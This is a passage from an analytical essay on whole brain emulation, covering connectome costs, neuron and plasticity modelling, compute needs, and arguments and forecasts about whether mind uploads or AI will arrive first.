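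That is a fall by a factor of 70 to 210, and most of it has to come from proofreading, which made up more than 95 per cent of the Wellcome estimate. Schons credits three techniques, including expansion microscopy, which allows cheaper light microscopes to replace electron microscopes.

The second comes from E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation that developed protein "barcodes". Each neuron receives its own combination of proteins, which coloured antibodies reveal, so that neighbouring neurons glow in different colours. If a branch disappears at a damaged spot and one appears on the other side, the colour shows whether both belong to the same neuron, which human proofreaders otherwise have to work out from shape alone.

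Google Research supplied the third, PATHFINDER, an AI system that traces and checks neurons. Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. A mouse brain contains $5 \times 10^{11}$ cubic micrometres, so the job would take 850 years at that rate, or five years if about 170 streams of work ran day and night. That workload is manageable and would need far fewer proofreaders than Wellcome had in mind.

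Nobody has mapped a mouse brain, so both prices are forecasts, and the lower one assumes that three new techniques will work together at a scale where none has been tried. The barcodes may also be difficult to use on people. Neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive, so anyone who wanted to be uploaded would need the treatment before death.

A connectome is only part of an emulation. In a passage that djbinder quotes, Schons guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars and the first human one tens of billions, provided that emulation first succeeds in an animal with fewer than a million neurons. He thinks the mouse emulation could easily cost ten times more, and he is even less certain about when a human emulation might come.

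### Working out how each neuron behaves

A wiring diagram shows which neurons can influence each other. To run it, researchers also need a rule for each neuron that turns the signals coming in into signals going out. One of the simplest in common use is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $V$ is the voltage across the neuron's membrane and $I(t)$ is the current arriving from other neurons. Incoming current pushes the voltage up, and without it the voltage leaks back towards its resting value $V_{\text{rest}}$, at a speed that depends on $\tau$. The resistance $R$ sets how far a given current moves the voltage. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a brief pulse, or "spike", to every neuron it connects to, and $V$ drops back. The connectome shows which neurons contribute to $I(t)$, but it doesn't directly give $\tau$,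 $R$, the threshold or the exact strength of each synapse.

More detailed models divide a neuron into compartments and use the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how electrical charge flows through channels in its membrane. These models take about 100 times as much computing, according to djbinder, and they need more measurements for every neuron. Nobody knows yet how much of this detail an emulation requires.

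In a living animal, researchers can find the missing numbers by recording the neurons' activity. The usual method is calcium imaging, in which a protein inside the neurons glows when they are active. Zanichelli and colleagues report recordings that cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or 1 per cent of the total. Most of these recordings capture 1 to 30 images per second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. In people, such recordings are possible only during medical treatment and cover tiny regions.

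Anyone making a human upload would therefore have to infer most of the neurons' behaviour from their structure and chemistry. Whether this is possible is one of the field's main disagreements, and studies of small animals give mixed evidence. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in worms' heads one at a time and measured how the signal spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because worm neurons also release chemicals that drift to neurons they don't touch.

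Vishwanathan and colleagues had more success with larval zebrafish. They mapped about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem and used the map to build a very simple model. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the model also drew on what physiologists already knew about the cell types. It correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

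Neither result settles the question for humans. The worm relies unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses, so it may be a misleadingly hard case. The fish model is a fairly easy one, because it covers a single well-studied function in about 2.4 per cent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to learn to predict behaviour from structure in animals where they can measure both, then apply the method to mammals. One larval zebrafish could help a lot. Scientists recorded more than 70,000 of its neurons for two hours and then imaged its brain, and the report projected that its connectome would be ready within about a year.

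### What researchers have run so far

The last step is to give the model a body. Simulated senses feed signals into the model brain, its output moves simulated muscles, and researchers compare the resulting behaviour with the real animal's. If the two differ, the model is missing something, although the comparison does not always show what.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a virtual *C. elegans* that can crawl. Signals pass from its neurons to its body but not back, so it moves without sensing anything. In BAAIWorm (2024), signals pass both ways. It has 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, each modelled in many compartments, and 96 muscles, and it follows a chemical trail in a zigzag similar to a real worm's. But its makers checked only five neurons individually against electrical recordings. They adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled that of real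 worms, so the resemblance is partly a result of that adjustment. djbinder still ranks it as the most advanced simulation of a whole organism as of 2026.

The worm is the best argument for pessimism about uploading. It has only 300 neurons and its wiring diagram has been available for nearly forty years, yet there is still no faithful emulation of it. Zanichelli and colleagues reply that the wiring alone was never enough. Researchers could not switch on worm neurons with light until 2005, tracking single neurons in a moving worm took longer, and no laboratory has all the necessary skills. This reasonably explains the lack of success in the early decades, but it also means that researchers with a human connectome might still be a long way from an upload.

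Some researchers train artificial neural networks to predict a worm's brain activity from its recent activity, without modelling the underlying biology. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms, if the trend continues. These models are simulations in the sense used here, because nothing in them corresponds to the worm's wiring.

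Fruit flies have given better results. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model of all the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain, wired according to a real connectome. Schons writes that the researchers sent simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. Each model neuron responded according to its inputs, the strength of its connections and whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. This activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model predicted which circuits take part in feeding and grooming. Its predictions came mostly from the wiring, unlike BAAIWorm's, so it is the best evidence so far that a connectome can capture much of a brain's function. However, the model reproduced only single acts, whereas a fly also courts, learns and has lasting individual habits.

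The company Eon Systems presented an embodied fly in 2026, which has drawn criticism. The significance of such a demonstration depends on how much of the movement the brain model controls. If separate software coordinates the legs, a lifelike walk is mainly evidence about that software, and the brain model's wiring may have determined little more than when the fly started walking.

For mice, Schons reports only models of brain regions, such as a column of visual cortex with 50,000 neurons. There is one human model with the full 86 billion neurons, which researchers at Fudan University in China ran in 2024 on 14,000 GPUs, the processors also used to train AI systems. It ran at 1/120 of real time, so simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours.

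The Fudan team had to guess the wiring, extrapolating it from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, because MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells or synapses. They also gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, which Schons considers five to ten times too few. The model shows that a computer can keep 86 billion simple model neurons running together, but because its wiring was guessed, it is neither a brain emulation nor an upload of the man who was scanned.

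### Why plasticity is the largest unknown

All of these models concern what a brain does over seconds or minutes. Synapses also become stronger or weaker within minutes to hours, and over days to weeks new ones form and old ones disappear. Most existing models leave these changes out, so every connection in them keeps the strength it started with.

djbinder compares such a model to an AI system whose training has stopped. It might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn, and would be about as badly off as Gibson's Dixie Flatline. Schons includes plasticity among the things that any viable emulation must have, and no existing model has everything on his list.

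The rules of plasticity are hard to discover because researchers can't watch neurons change in enough detail. Researchers would need many examples of a known type of neuron, in a known state, receiving a known input and ending up in a new state some hours later. But the microscopes with enough resolution work only on dead tissue, so each brain gives a single snapshot. Neurons in a dish are easier to study, though they may not behave as they do in a brain.

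djbinder's suggestion is to grow neurons in dishes in huge numbers, stimulate them, and fix them at different moments. One measurement would cost $30 to $100. A million would come to about $100 million, which is small next to the price of a human scan, but a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number is closer. Researchers worked out the classic rule for how the timing of spikes changes one type of synapse from about a hundred recordings. No one has attempted the full rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has between 100 and 1,000 types.

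Computer simulations of the molecules inside a synapse could in principle replace the dishes, but they are currently 1,000 to 10,000 times more expensive per measurement. One recent simulation of ten seconds in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on which many synapses sit, took about 2,400 processor-core hours and covered only one of the chemical pathways involved.

Second-to-second thought seems to tolerate errors in the rules, since people who lose a large amount of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Learning and mood are more sensitive. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, some sedatives impair memory formation, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how a person thinks. djbinder concludes that an upload with slightly wrong rules would be like the original person on a long course of some drug, still recognisable but with a different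 personality and different habits of learning.

An upload could therefore pass every test on its first day and become somebody else over the following year. Observing a year of such drift would take a year, unless the upload runs faster than real time.

djbinder thinks people differ mostly in their wiring and not in the rules that change it, so scientists might have to discover the rules only once. The enzyme example suggests that this isn't entirely true, since people's genes differ and some of the differences affect the rules. But if researchers understood the rules down to the level of proteins, they could adjust them for each person using a DNA sample.

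### How much computing an upload needs

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at several levels of biological detail. A network of simple spiking neurons would need about $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, detailed electrical models about $10^{22}$, and models that include the cell's chemistry about $10^{25}$. Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap expected the required level of detail to fall somewhere in that range.

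The detailed case of Zanichelli and colleagues is near the lower end. It gives each neuron five compartments and updates the whole brain 10,000 times per second. djbinder breaks the total down as follows:

$$\underbrace{8.6 \times 10^{10} \times 3.45 \times 10^{6}}_{\text{neurons}} + \underbrace{1.7 \times 10^{14} \times 8 \times 10^{4}}_{\text{synapses}} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

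The synapses account for 98 per cent of this, and the figure does not include long-term plasticity. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, reaches about $6.7 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s on this kind of work, so one upload would need about 209,000 of them for the arithmetic alone. Moving the data for every synapse in and out of memory 10,000 times per second would take even more chips.

djbinder's main saving is to skip updates when nothing happens. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times per second, so in nearly all of the 10,000 steps a given synapse has nothing to do. A program can leave it alone until a spike arrives and then calculate in one go how it has changed since the last one. At one spike per second, that takes about 100 operations instead of 80,000. The neurons themselves still need continuous updating, and the chips have to tell each other about spikes, so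 the saving for the whole model is between 10 and 50 times rather than 800.

The next limit is memory, because the computer has to store the state of every synapse, active or not. With plasticity included, this takes about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one upload would need about 40,000 chips. Deleting the weakest synapses might reduce this to 10,000. At $2 per chip per hour, running an upload would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The middle estimate, 20,000 chips, would cost about $350 million a year. djbinder thinks such an upload could run at up to about five times human speed.

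The lower end of the range is the most doubtful because it depends on deleting a large share of the synapses, up to 90 per cent in the most aggressive version. No one has tested what that does to a detailed brain model, and deleting even a weak synapse may remove part of somebody's memory. The number of synapses is also uncertain. If the Fudan model had five to ten times too few, a human brain has about 260 to 520 trillion, and the memory and chips needed would rise by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

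Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chip holds 288 gigabytes, so 3.5 petabytes would fit on about 12,000 of them without deleting anything. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 1 to 2 terabytes, which would fit on seven of these chips, but no complete mouse connectome exists.

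## Arguments for uploads first and for AI first

Nobody has mapped a mouse brain yet, so a human upload must be years and may be many decades away. Uploads could still come first if human-level AI were even further away. The best-known defender of this view is Robin Hanson, who studied physics, did AI research for nine years and later became an economist.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

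Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares uploading to porting, the job of moving a program to a new kind of computer. Programmers can port a program without knowing how it works, as long as they understand the language its author used. Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, a talk about his 2016 book of the same name, explains one way to do it. The programmers write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and then run the old program unchanged. ("Em" is his short word for a brain emulation.)

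For a brain, the equivalent of the language is the behaviour of small parts such as cells and synapses. As in Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis, neuroscientists would need the rules for each kind of part and a record of how one brain's parts connect, but they would not need to know how the parts together produce a joke or a mathematical proof. AI researchers, as Hanson saw it in 1994, have to work that out for themselves. If this is one of the hardest design problems, computers will match the brain's computing power long before anyone can program them to think, and the first human-level software will be a copied brain.

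Hanson argues from physics that a good enough model of the brain's small parts should exist. The parts are finite and interact locally, and a brain keeps working through small disturbances, so a model with limited detail should be enough. He admits such a model may be hard to find.

Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out another advantage in their 2008 roadmap. Emulation has a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers at the time had no clear measure of how far they were from theirs. A connectomics laboratory can count the neurons it has mapped and work out what each one cost. (Plasticity is the exception, since nobody knows how many measurements it will take.)

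The rest of the argument concerns the pace of AI. Hanson asked researchers who had spent at least 20 years in the field how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent, with no noticeable acceleration. At a constant rate, the whole distance takes

$$\frac{20}{0.10} = 200 \text{ years} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{20}{0.05} = 400 \text{ years}$$

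Emulation needs cheap parallel computers, fine enough scans and good models of every kind of brain cell, and Hanson thought these could all plausibly be ready within about a century. That leaves a margin of at least a hundred years before AI. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says the one-century estimate isn't central to his argument, since emulation could take many centuries and still arrive first if AI took longer.

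### What happened to the estimate of AI's pace

Hanson's survey had critics from the start. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) reports the blogger Scott Alexander's complaint that Hanson had rejected surveys with validated methods in favour of informal ones that fitted his position better. The researchers may well have described the previous 20 years correctly, but the premise that the next 20 would be like them turned out to be wrong.

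METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The length has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days from 2024 on. METR later lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is too little to undo the acceleration. The results contradict the claim of "no noticeable acceleration", but they can't be converted into a percentage of the way to human-level ability, because most of the tasks involve software.

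The extrapolation is very sensitive to this. Suppose the researchers were right about the past, but the yearly rate of progress then began doubling every five years. If $r$ is the starting rate, 0.5 per cent of the distance per year on the higher answer and 0.25 per cent on the lower, the time $t$ needed to cover the whole distance satisfies

$$r\int_0^t 2^{s/5}\,ds = 1$$

With a five-year doubling, which is only an illustration, the estimate falls from centuries to 24 years if the researchers said 10 per cent and 29 years if they said 5, so the difference between their answers hardly matters.

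In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson replies to evidence of this kind. He recalls reading about dramatic AI demonstrations in 1983, as a graduate student, and leaving for Silicon Valley because he thought human-level AI must be close. He says similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He prefers to look at where income goes. Far more goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI, whose share he describes as very low and rising very slowly.

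This is a sensible test, because a customer has more reason than a journalist to notice when a system doesn't work. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026 (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so the two companies' combined revenue is something like a thousandth of it. Hanson is still right that the share is small, but it is no longer rising slowly.

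*Researcher Returns Diminish* describes the usual route to AI as hand-coded algorithms, including statistical ones, so it assumes a choice between writing intelligence by hand and copying it from a brain. That assumption failed too, because language models do neither. Engineers write the training procedure by hand, but the model learns its abilities from text, and nobody had to work out how to write a sonnet to build a model that can write one. Copying a brain therefore isn't the only way to get intelligence without understanding it. It also takes more hardware than Hanson assumed in 1994. The $10^{19}$ FLOP/s given by Zanichelli and colleagues is about ten thousand times his example of $10^{15}$ instructions per second.

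Language models have apparently not changed Hanson's mind much. In his piece on the 1983 demonstrations, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. That is a much weaker claim than expecting emulation to come first even if it took many centuries. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that in 2024 he still expected emulations before other forms of cheap AGI. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he allows that AI might come to dominate the economy either as emulations or in "more alien forms". In September 2026 he was blogging mostly about culture and morality, and none of that month's titles is about which will come first.

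Hanson also argues that uploads would matter even if capable AI already existed. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, on Overcoming Bias, he says that people lose work to computers partly because human minds are stuck on biological hardware that barely improves. Uploads would run on the same hardware as AI and could take many of those jobs back. He thinks uploads would keep some of those jobs for a long time, because mental work is so varied and a brain's software is unusually well integrated. He estimates an 80 per cent chance that his book will be a useful guide to such a period.

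This depends on AI improving piecemeal. Hanson calls it "pretty crazy" to assume that one team will find a few key insights and quickly build a system that beats everyone at nearly everything. So far he is right that no single team has left the rest far behind. But he expected broad ability to come from slowly collecting many specific tools, whereas one language model can now draft a contract, fix a program and translate a poem. Early uploads would also have trouble taking back jobs if they cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, as djbinder estimates.

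### Aircraft, birds and half-copied brains

The oldest argument for AI first is that engineers rarely copy nature part by part. AISafety.info compares predicting which will come first to guessing in 1900, three years before the Wright brothers flew, whether the first flying machine would flap its wings. Studying how birds fly helps people build a fixed-wing aeroplane, which is conceptually much simpler than a bird. Anyone with a mostly working mechanical bird could also adapt it into an aeroplane before perfecting the bird.

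Hanson could object that flight has a compact theory and thinking may not. He has said he doubts that anyone will find a grand theory of intelligence that makes everything easier. This was a good objection ten years ago, but language models have weakened it by becoming useful without such a theory. The analogy with flight is still weaker than it seems, because an aeroplane only has to fly, whereas human-level AI has to do roughly all the mental work that people do.

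A separate literature covers the second half of the analogy, about adapting an unfinished bird. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three routes to AGI: "de novo" AI (built from the ground up), neuromorphic AI, and brain emulation.

| Route | What engineers take from the brain | Main technologies they need |
|---|---|---|
| De novo AI | Nothing in particular | Computing hardware, AI research |
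| Neuromorphic AI | General principles | Computing hardware, neuroscience |
| Brain emulation | The details of one person's brain | More hardware, more detailed neuroscience, nanoscale probes |

Most progress towards emulation is also progress towards neuromorphic AI. If a team discovered how the cortex learns and published the principle, AI engineers could use it years before anyone had scanned a whole human brain. The engineers could fill gaps in the brain model with their own algorithms, which someone trying to preserve a particular person could not do. So even if de novo AI stalled, neuromorphic AI would probably still arrive before uploads.

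The discovery that uploading most needs, the rules of synaptic plasticity, might help AI sooner. Nobody knows these rules, and an upload can't live a normal life without plasticity. Language models have a similar gap. A post on timelines from the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) attributes their limited use in large companies to missing abilities, and the first it discusses is continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. If neuroscientists worked out how synapses store a day's experience, AI companies would be among the most eager readers, and they could test the idea within weeks.

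The probes in the table, which no one has built, would be small enough to record the activity inside cells and synapses throughout a living brain. Eth considers emulation unlikely without them, because much of a neuron's processing happens inside the cell and can't be observed in dead tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scans of dead brains and experiments on neurons in dishes would be enough. The zebrafish study in which a wiring map helped predict activity in other fish slightly supports their view, but it covered only one simple function. If Eth is right, emulation is even further behind than the scanning costs suggest.

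According to Eth, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also compares the three routes, but by safety. Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI the most dangerous because it would be messier than de novo AI, and so harder to align with human values, and would lack the compassion that a copied person might have. Trying to build uploads might produce neuromorphic AI by accident. Even if uploads did come first, somebody would later build de novo AI, so humanity would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Bostrom therefore leans towards de novo AI.

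Eth disagrees and would like uploads first, because uploads of careful, able people could think quickly and would be well placed to build de novo AI safely. He also thinks better probes would make uploads more likely to arrive first, even if the probes sped up neuromorphic AI as well. Neuromorphic AI and uploads share most of their technology, so he expects them to arrive close together, which makes a small push more likely to change their order. Suppose, for illustration, that uploads could arrive anywhere from five years before neuromorphic AI to five years after, with every date equally likely. A two-year push for uploads would then change which came first in 20 per cent of cases. If neuromorphic AI could similarly arrive anywhere from 25 years before de novo AI to 25 years after, a two-year push for neuromorphic AI would change their order in only 4 per cent of cases.

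The argument's weak point is its assumption that uploads are as likely to arrive before AI as after it. If neuromorphic AI needs only part of what uploads need, it will almost always arrive first, and a two-year push for uploads would rarely change the order.

The spillover argument remains mostly untested, because de novo AI advanced too fast for anyone to need insights from uploading research. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which Eth counts as de novo research, and their artificial neurons borrow very little from neuroscience. So far, connectomics has gained more from AI than it has contributed to AI research. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports that Niccolò Zanichelli told about thirty researchers near Oxford that machine learning had revolutionised connectomics. This favours a mixed path, in which AI reaches human level first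 and then helps to finish the work on uploading.

### Money and people

Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Participants at the 2023 workshop voted for the most promising projects, and the winner received a $3,000 grant. By contrast, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan to invest $725 billion in 2026, a large part of it in data centres for AI (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). At that rate, they would spend $100 million, the amount Maximilian Schons wants for a mouse connectome, in a little over an hour.

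Uploading is a smaller field than AI, but it could succeed first if its problem is easier. Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, told the same workshop that uploading a human brain might be possible within five years, and that scanning every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. More than three of those five years have passed. djbinder's lowest estimate for a human scan is $4 billion, forty times McIntyre's upper limit, and it assumes a microscope that doesn't exist yet.

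Hanson wrote in 1994 that there should be "big money" in creating uploads once they could work for a living, but this relied on his assumption that there would be no human-level AI to compete with. Jacob Cannell said at the workshop that to attract investors who want workers, an upload must cost no more in total than an AI that does the same job. Every improvement in AI makes this harder. Once AI is ahead, the commercial case for uploading weakens, and the remaining customers are people who want to survive their own deaths. Some of them may be rich enough to matter, but they have not yet paid for even a mouse to be uploaded.

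### Whether uploading is possible at all

Some critics reject both orders because they think nobody will ever upload a mind. In *The Cyborg Myth*, which began as a talk in Vienna in February 2026, Jaeger puts the chance that uploading will ever make people immortal at "basically zero". He sets aside the technical obstacles and argues against computational functionalism, the view that a mind is a pattern of computation that any suitable material could carry.

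Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers supported this view with a thought experiment based on Moravec's robot surgery. Devices that do exactly the same job replace your neurons one at a time. Your behaviour never changes, and no single swap seems to be the moment your mind disappears. So, they argue, your mind must depend on what the parts do, whatever they are made of. Chalmers adds that if your experience faded along the way, you would sincerely insist that colours looked as bright as ever while they were going dull. He finds it implausible that someone reasoning normally could be so wrong about their own experience.

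Jaeger's main objection is that nobody could know whether the device does exactly the same job. Engineers know what a ship's plank is for because they designed the ship, but a neuron is a living cell that grows, maintains itself and responds to hormones and other kinds of cell, and what it does depends on its history. He thinks it is impossible to list all its functions in advance. Proponents of the thought experiment assume that only electrical spikes passing along fixed connections matter, which is close to what they are trying to prove. He adds that each swap takes time and removes a whole cell, so the mind might be lost at one particular swap after all. He says the burden of proof lies with those who think otherwise.

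He is right that the thought experiment assumes a perfect replacement, so it shows at most what would follow if engineers had one. A functionalist can answer that an emulation needs the local rules that produce a neuron's behaviour, not a list of everything the neuron might do, just as a weather model contains no list of future storms. An emulation can also model more than spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates extend to models that include the cell's chemistry, which need ten million times the computing power of the simplest spiking networks. People also survive the death of individual neurons throughout life, so one imperfect replacement is unlikely to be fatal.

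The disagreement is therefore about whether such local rules exist. Jaeger accepts that cells obey ordinary physics, but says that physical law constrains their behaviour without determining it. Hanson argues the opposite, on the grounds that physics is finite and local. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano agrees with Hanson's conclusion, and SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019) quotes his view that no law of physics prevents uploading, although it may take centuries. The functionalists seem to have the better case on behaviour, because Jaeger names no physical process that a sufficiently detailed model must miss. But modelling every molecule might take so much computation that being possible in principle would matter very little.

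*The Simulation That Failed*, an essay against uploading, bases its main argument on the lack of a faithful emulation of the worm *C. elegans*. This is good evidence that knowing a nervous system's wiring is not enough to emulate it, but weaker evidence that emulation is impossible.

The objection can mean two things, and only one of them affects the order. If a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour but not their experience, emulations could still arrive before AI, take jobs and claim to be people. Hanson makes this point when he says that an upload must act as if it feels, because it acts like the original. Whether anyone had really moved into the computer would be a separate question. If a computer can't reproduce even the behaviour, then uploads never arrive and can't come first. In symbols,

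$$P(\text{uploads first}) = P(\text{possible}) \times P(\text{uploads first} \mid \text{possible})$$

Someone who gives Jaeger even odds of being right about behaviour should halve their probability that uploads come first. His argument has no bearing on the last term, which depends on the pace of AI and on funding. It also gives AI developers little reason to expect delay, because they don't need to preserve anybody's mind.

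### What would still favour uploads first

A halt to AI development would have to last as long as uploading takes. David Dalrymple, one of the optimists at the 2023 workshop, outlined a ten-year plan for uploading. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. A strict ban on advanced chips or good AI would also delay uploading, because running one upload takes more than ten thousand of those chips and tracing neurons takes good AI. A ban that allowed both would have to stop people from using the new neuroscience to build neuromorphic AI, possibly for decades.

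A stall in machine learning would give uploads a better chance of coming first, especially if AI remained excellent at tracing neurons through images but never learned to pick up a job as a person does. Connectomics would keep its best tool, and human-level workers would still be valuable enough for someone to pay to copy them. Hanson described a similar world in 1994. The difficulties with continual learning make such a stall conceivable, though METR's figures show no sign of one up to early 2026.

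More money would help. Schons guesses that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, and even $50 billion would be only about 7 per cent of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026. But his guess assumes that emulation has already worked in an animal with fewer than a million neurons, and more money can shorten the research only so far. Researchers would still have to find the rules of plasticity, test them in small animals, move on to mice, and then wait to see whether the emulated animals stayed themselves. Lisa Thiergart told the workshop in 2023 that she had shortened her estimate for the arrival of dangerous AI from ten years to five. If she is roughly right, a large emulation programme that started today would be too late unless something slowed AI down.

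## What surveys, models and forecasting platforms say

Most forecasters who have estimated the chance that mind uploading will arrive before other forms of human-level AI put it at a few per cent or less. Several hundred of them are on Metaculus, a website that collects volunteers' probabilities and later scores them for accuracy. In October 2025, the forecast for the Metaculus question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016) was 1 per cent, with 434 forecasters. When the question had 429 forecasters, the forecast was 1.5 per cent, with a range of 1 to 3 per cent.

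The question opened in November 2016, so some of the forecasts may be years old. Forecasters also have little to gain from working out whether the right answer is 1 per cent or 0.3 per cent. The wording covers any emulation of a human brain, including a generic model that does not reproduce any particular person, so the figure for uploads of real people should be lower still. Metaculus also has a narrower question on whether mind uploading will happen before AGI. In a 2026 copy of the site's question list, the forecast is 0.5 per cent, from only 92 forecasters.

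Daniel Eth, who argued in 2017 that uploads-first would be the safer order, now gives about 3 per cent to emulation arriving before any other kind of AGI. He says he used to be a lot more optimistic. His figure appears in a comment on *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a small play-money market on the site Manifold, where the price was 38 per cent. Eth thinks that is far too high. He gives about 1 per cent to emulation coming first and arriving by 2053, and roughly 60 per cent to AGI by then, so

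$$P(\text{upload by 2053} \mid \text{no AGI}) \approx \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.60} = 0.025$$

The market price is fifteen times as high, but traders have little reason to correct it because so little is at stake. If Eth is right, a long stall in AI wouldn't help uploads much before mid-century, because uploading probably wouldn't be ready by then either. He puts most of his 3 per cent on later dates.

### A survey about consciousness

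A much higher number comes from Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, who surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They included philosophers, AI researchers, professional forecasters and people who study digital minds, which the survey defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants divided 100 per cent between the kinds of system that might be the first digital mind and the possibility that there will never be one. They also judged whether each kind could have experiences in principle. The medians were:

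| Kind of system | Could have experiences in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 70% | 50% |
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic | 85% | 10% |
| None, ever | Not asked | 20% |

The mean for brain simulations was 18 per cent, or about 23 per cent of what remains after excluding the possibility that no digital mind ever exists.

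The chance that uploads come before AGI must be lower than this 15 per cent, probably by a lot, because the question is about consciousness and AGI might not be conscious. If a machine-learning AGI arrived in 2032 and did most of the world's work without feeling anything, somebody who uploaded in 2082 would still be the first digital mind. Participants who expected that history would have put it under brain simulations, even though AGI came first.

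Caviola and Saad also asked how likely the first digital minds were to precede AGI, and the median answer was 27.5 per cent. The estimate covers every kind of digital mind, including any chatbot that has feelings. One reason participants gave for expecting AGI first was that emulation could come first only if governments coordinated a halt to machine-learning AGI.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. Estimates differed widely between groups of participants. The AI research and policy experts gave a median probability of 50 per cent that digital minds will exist by 2040, while the seven professional forecasters gave a median of 15 per cent.

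### When a human brain might be emulated

Forecasts of the date differ by decades, and the best-documented one comes from a simple computer model. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, started from the idea that emulation needs enough computing power, a good enough scan, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. Nobody knows when any of these will be ready. A Monte Carlo model deals with this by drawing each unknown at random from a plausible range, working out the result, and doing the same thing again many times. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs draws:

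- the level of biological detail an emulation needs, centred near detailed electrical models of neurons, which determines the computing power
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely
- a future for computer prices, from a curve fitted to a random resample of historical data, which eventually levels off
- a start date for serious work on scanning, at any time in the following 30 years
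- the time scanning then takes, typically about a decade, and the time the neuroscience takes, with a much wider spread

Emulation arrives in each run when the slowest part is done:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

The model's median date is 2064, and half of its dates fall between 2053 and 2080. Some later papers wrongly attribute the 2064 figure to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap.

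That median also covers only the runs in which emulation happens. In 20 per cent of runs, computers never become good enough. Half of all runs succeed by about 2070. With an older set of computer prices, the median for successful runs falls to 2059, but 51 per cent of runs never succeed, so there is no median date across all runs. Sandberg says nobody should take such percentages as serious limits on whether emulation will happen.

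Hanson liked the exercise, but in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* he calls it "crazy implausible" that the cost of computing will soon permanently stop falling, and he points out that budgets that never grow imply an end to economic growth. His objection is fair for the runs that never succeed. But when Sandberg tried a curve with no floor, the median moved later, to 2115, because the curve followed the slower long-run trend in prices and missed the faster improvement after 2000. The choice of curve alone can therefore move the median date by more than fifty years.

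Sandberg describes the model's inputs as largely his "own guesses". In 56 per cent of his main runs, hardware arrives last. That share may now be too high, since djbinder's middle estimate of $350 million a year to run an upload is already within Sandberg's range of budgets. But that estimate assumes fairly simple neuron models, and djbinder reckons that detailed ones take about 100 times as much computing as the simplest. If simple models are enough, the date depends mostly on scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg considered the neuroscience the hardest part to estimate.

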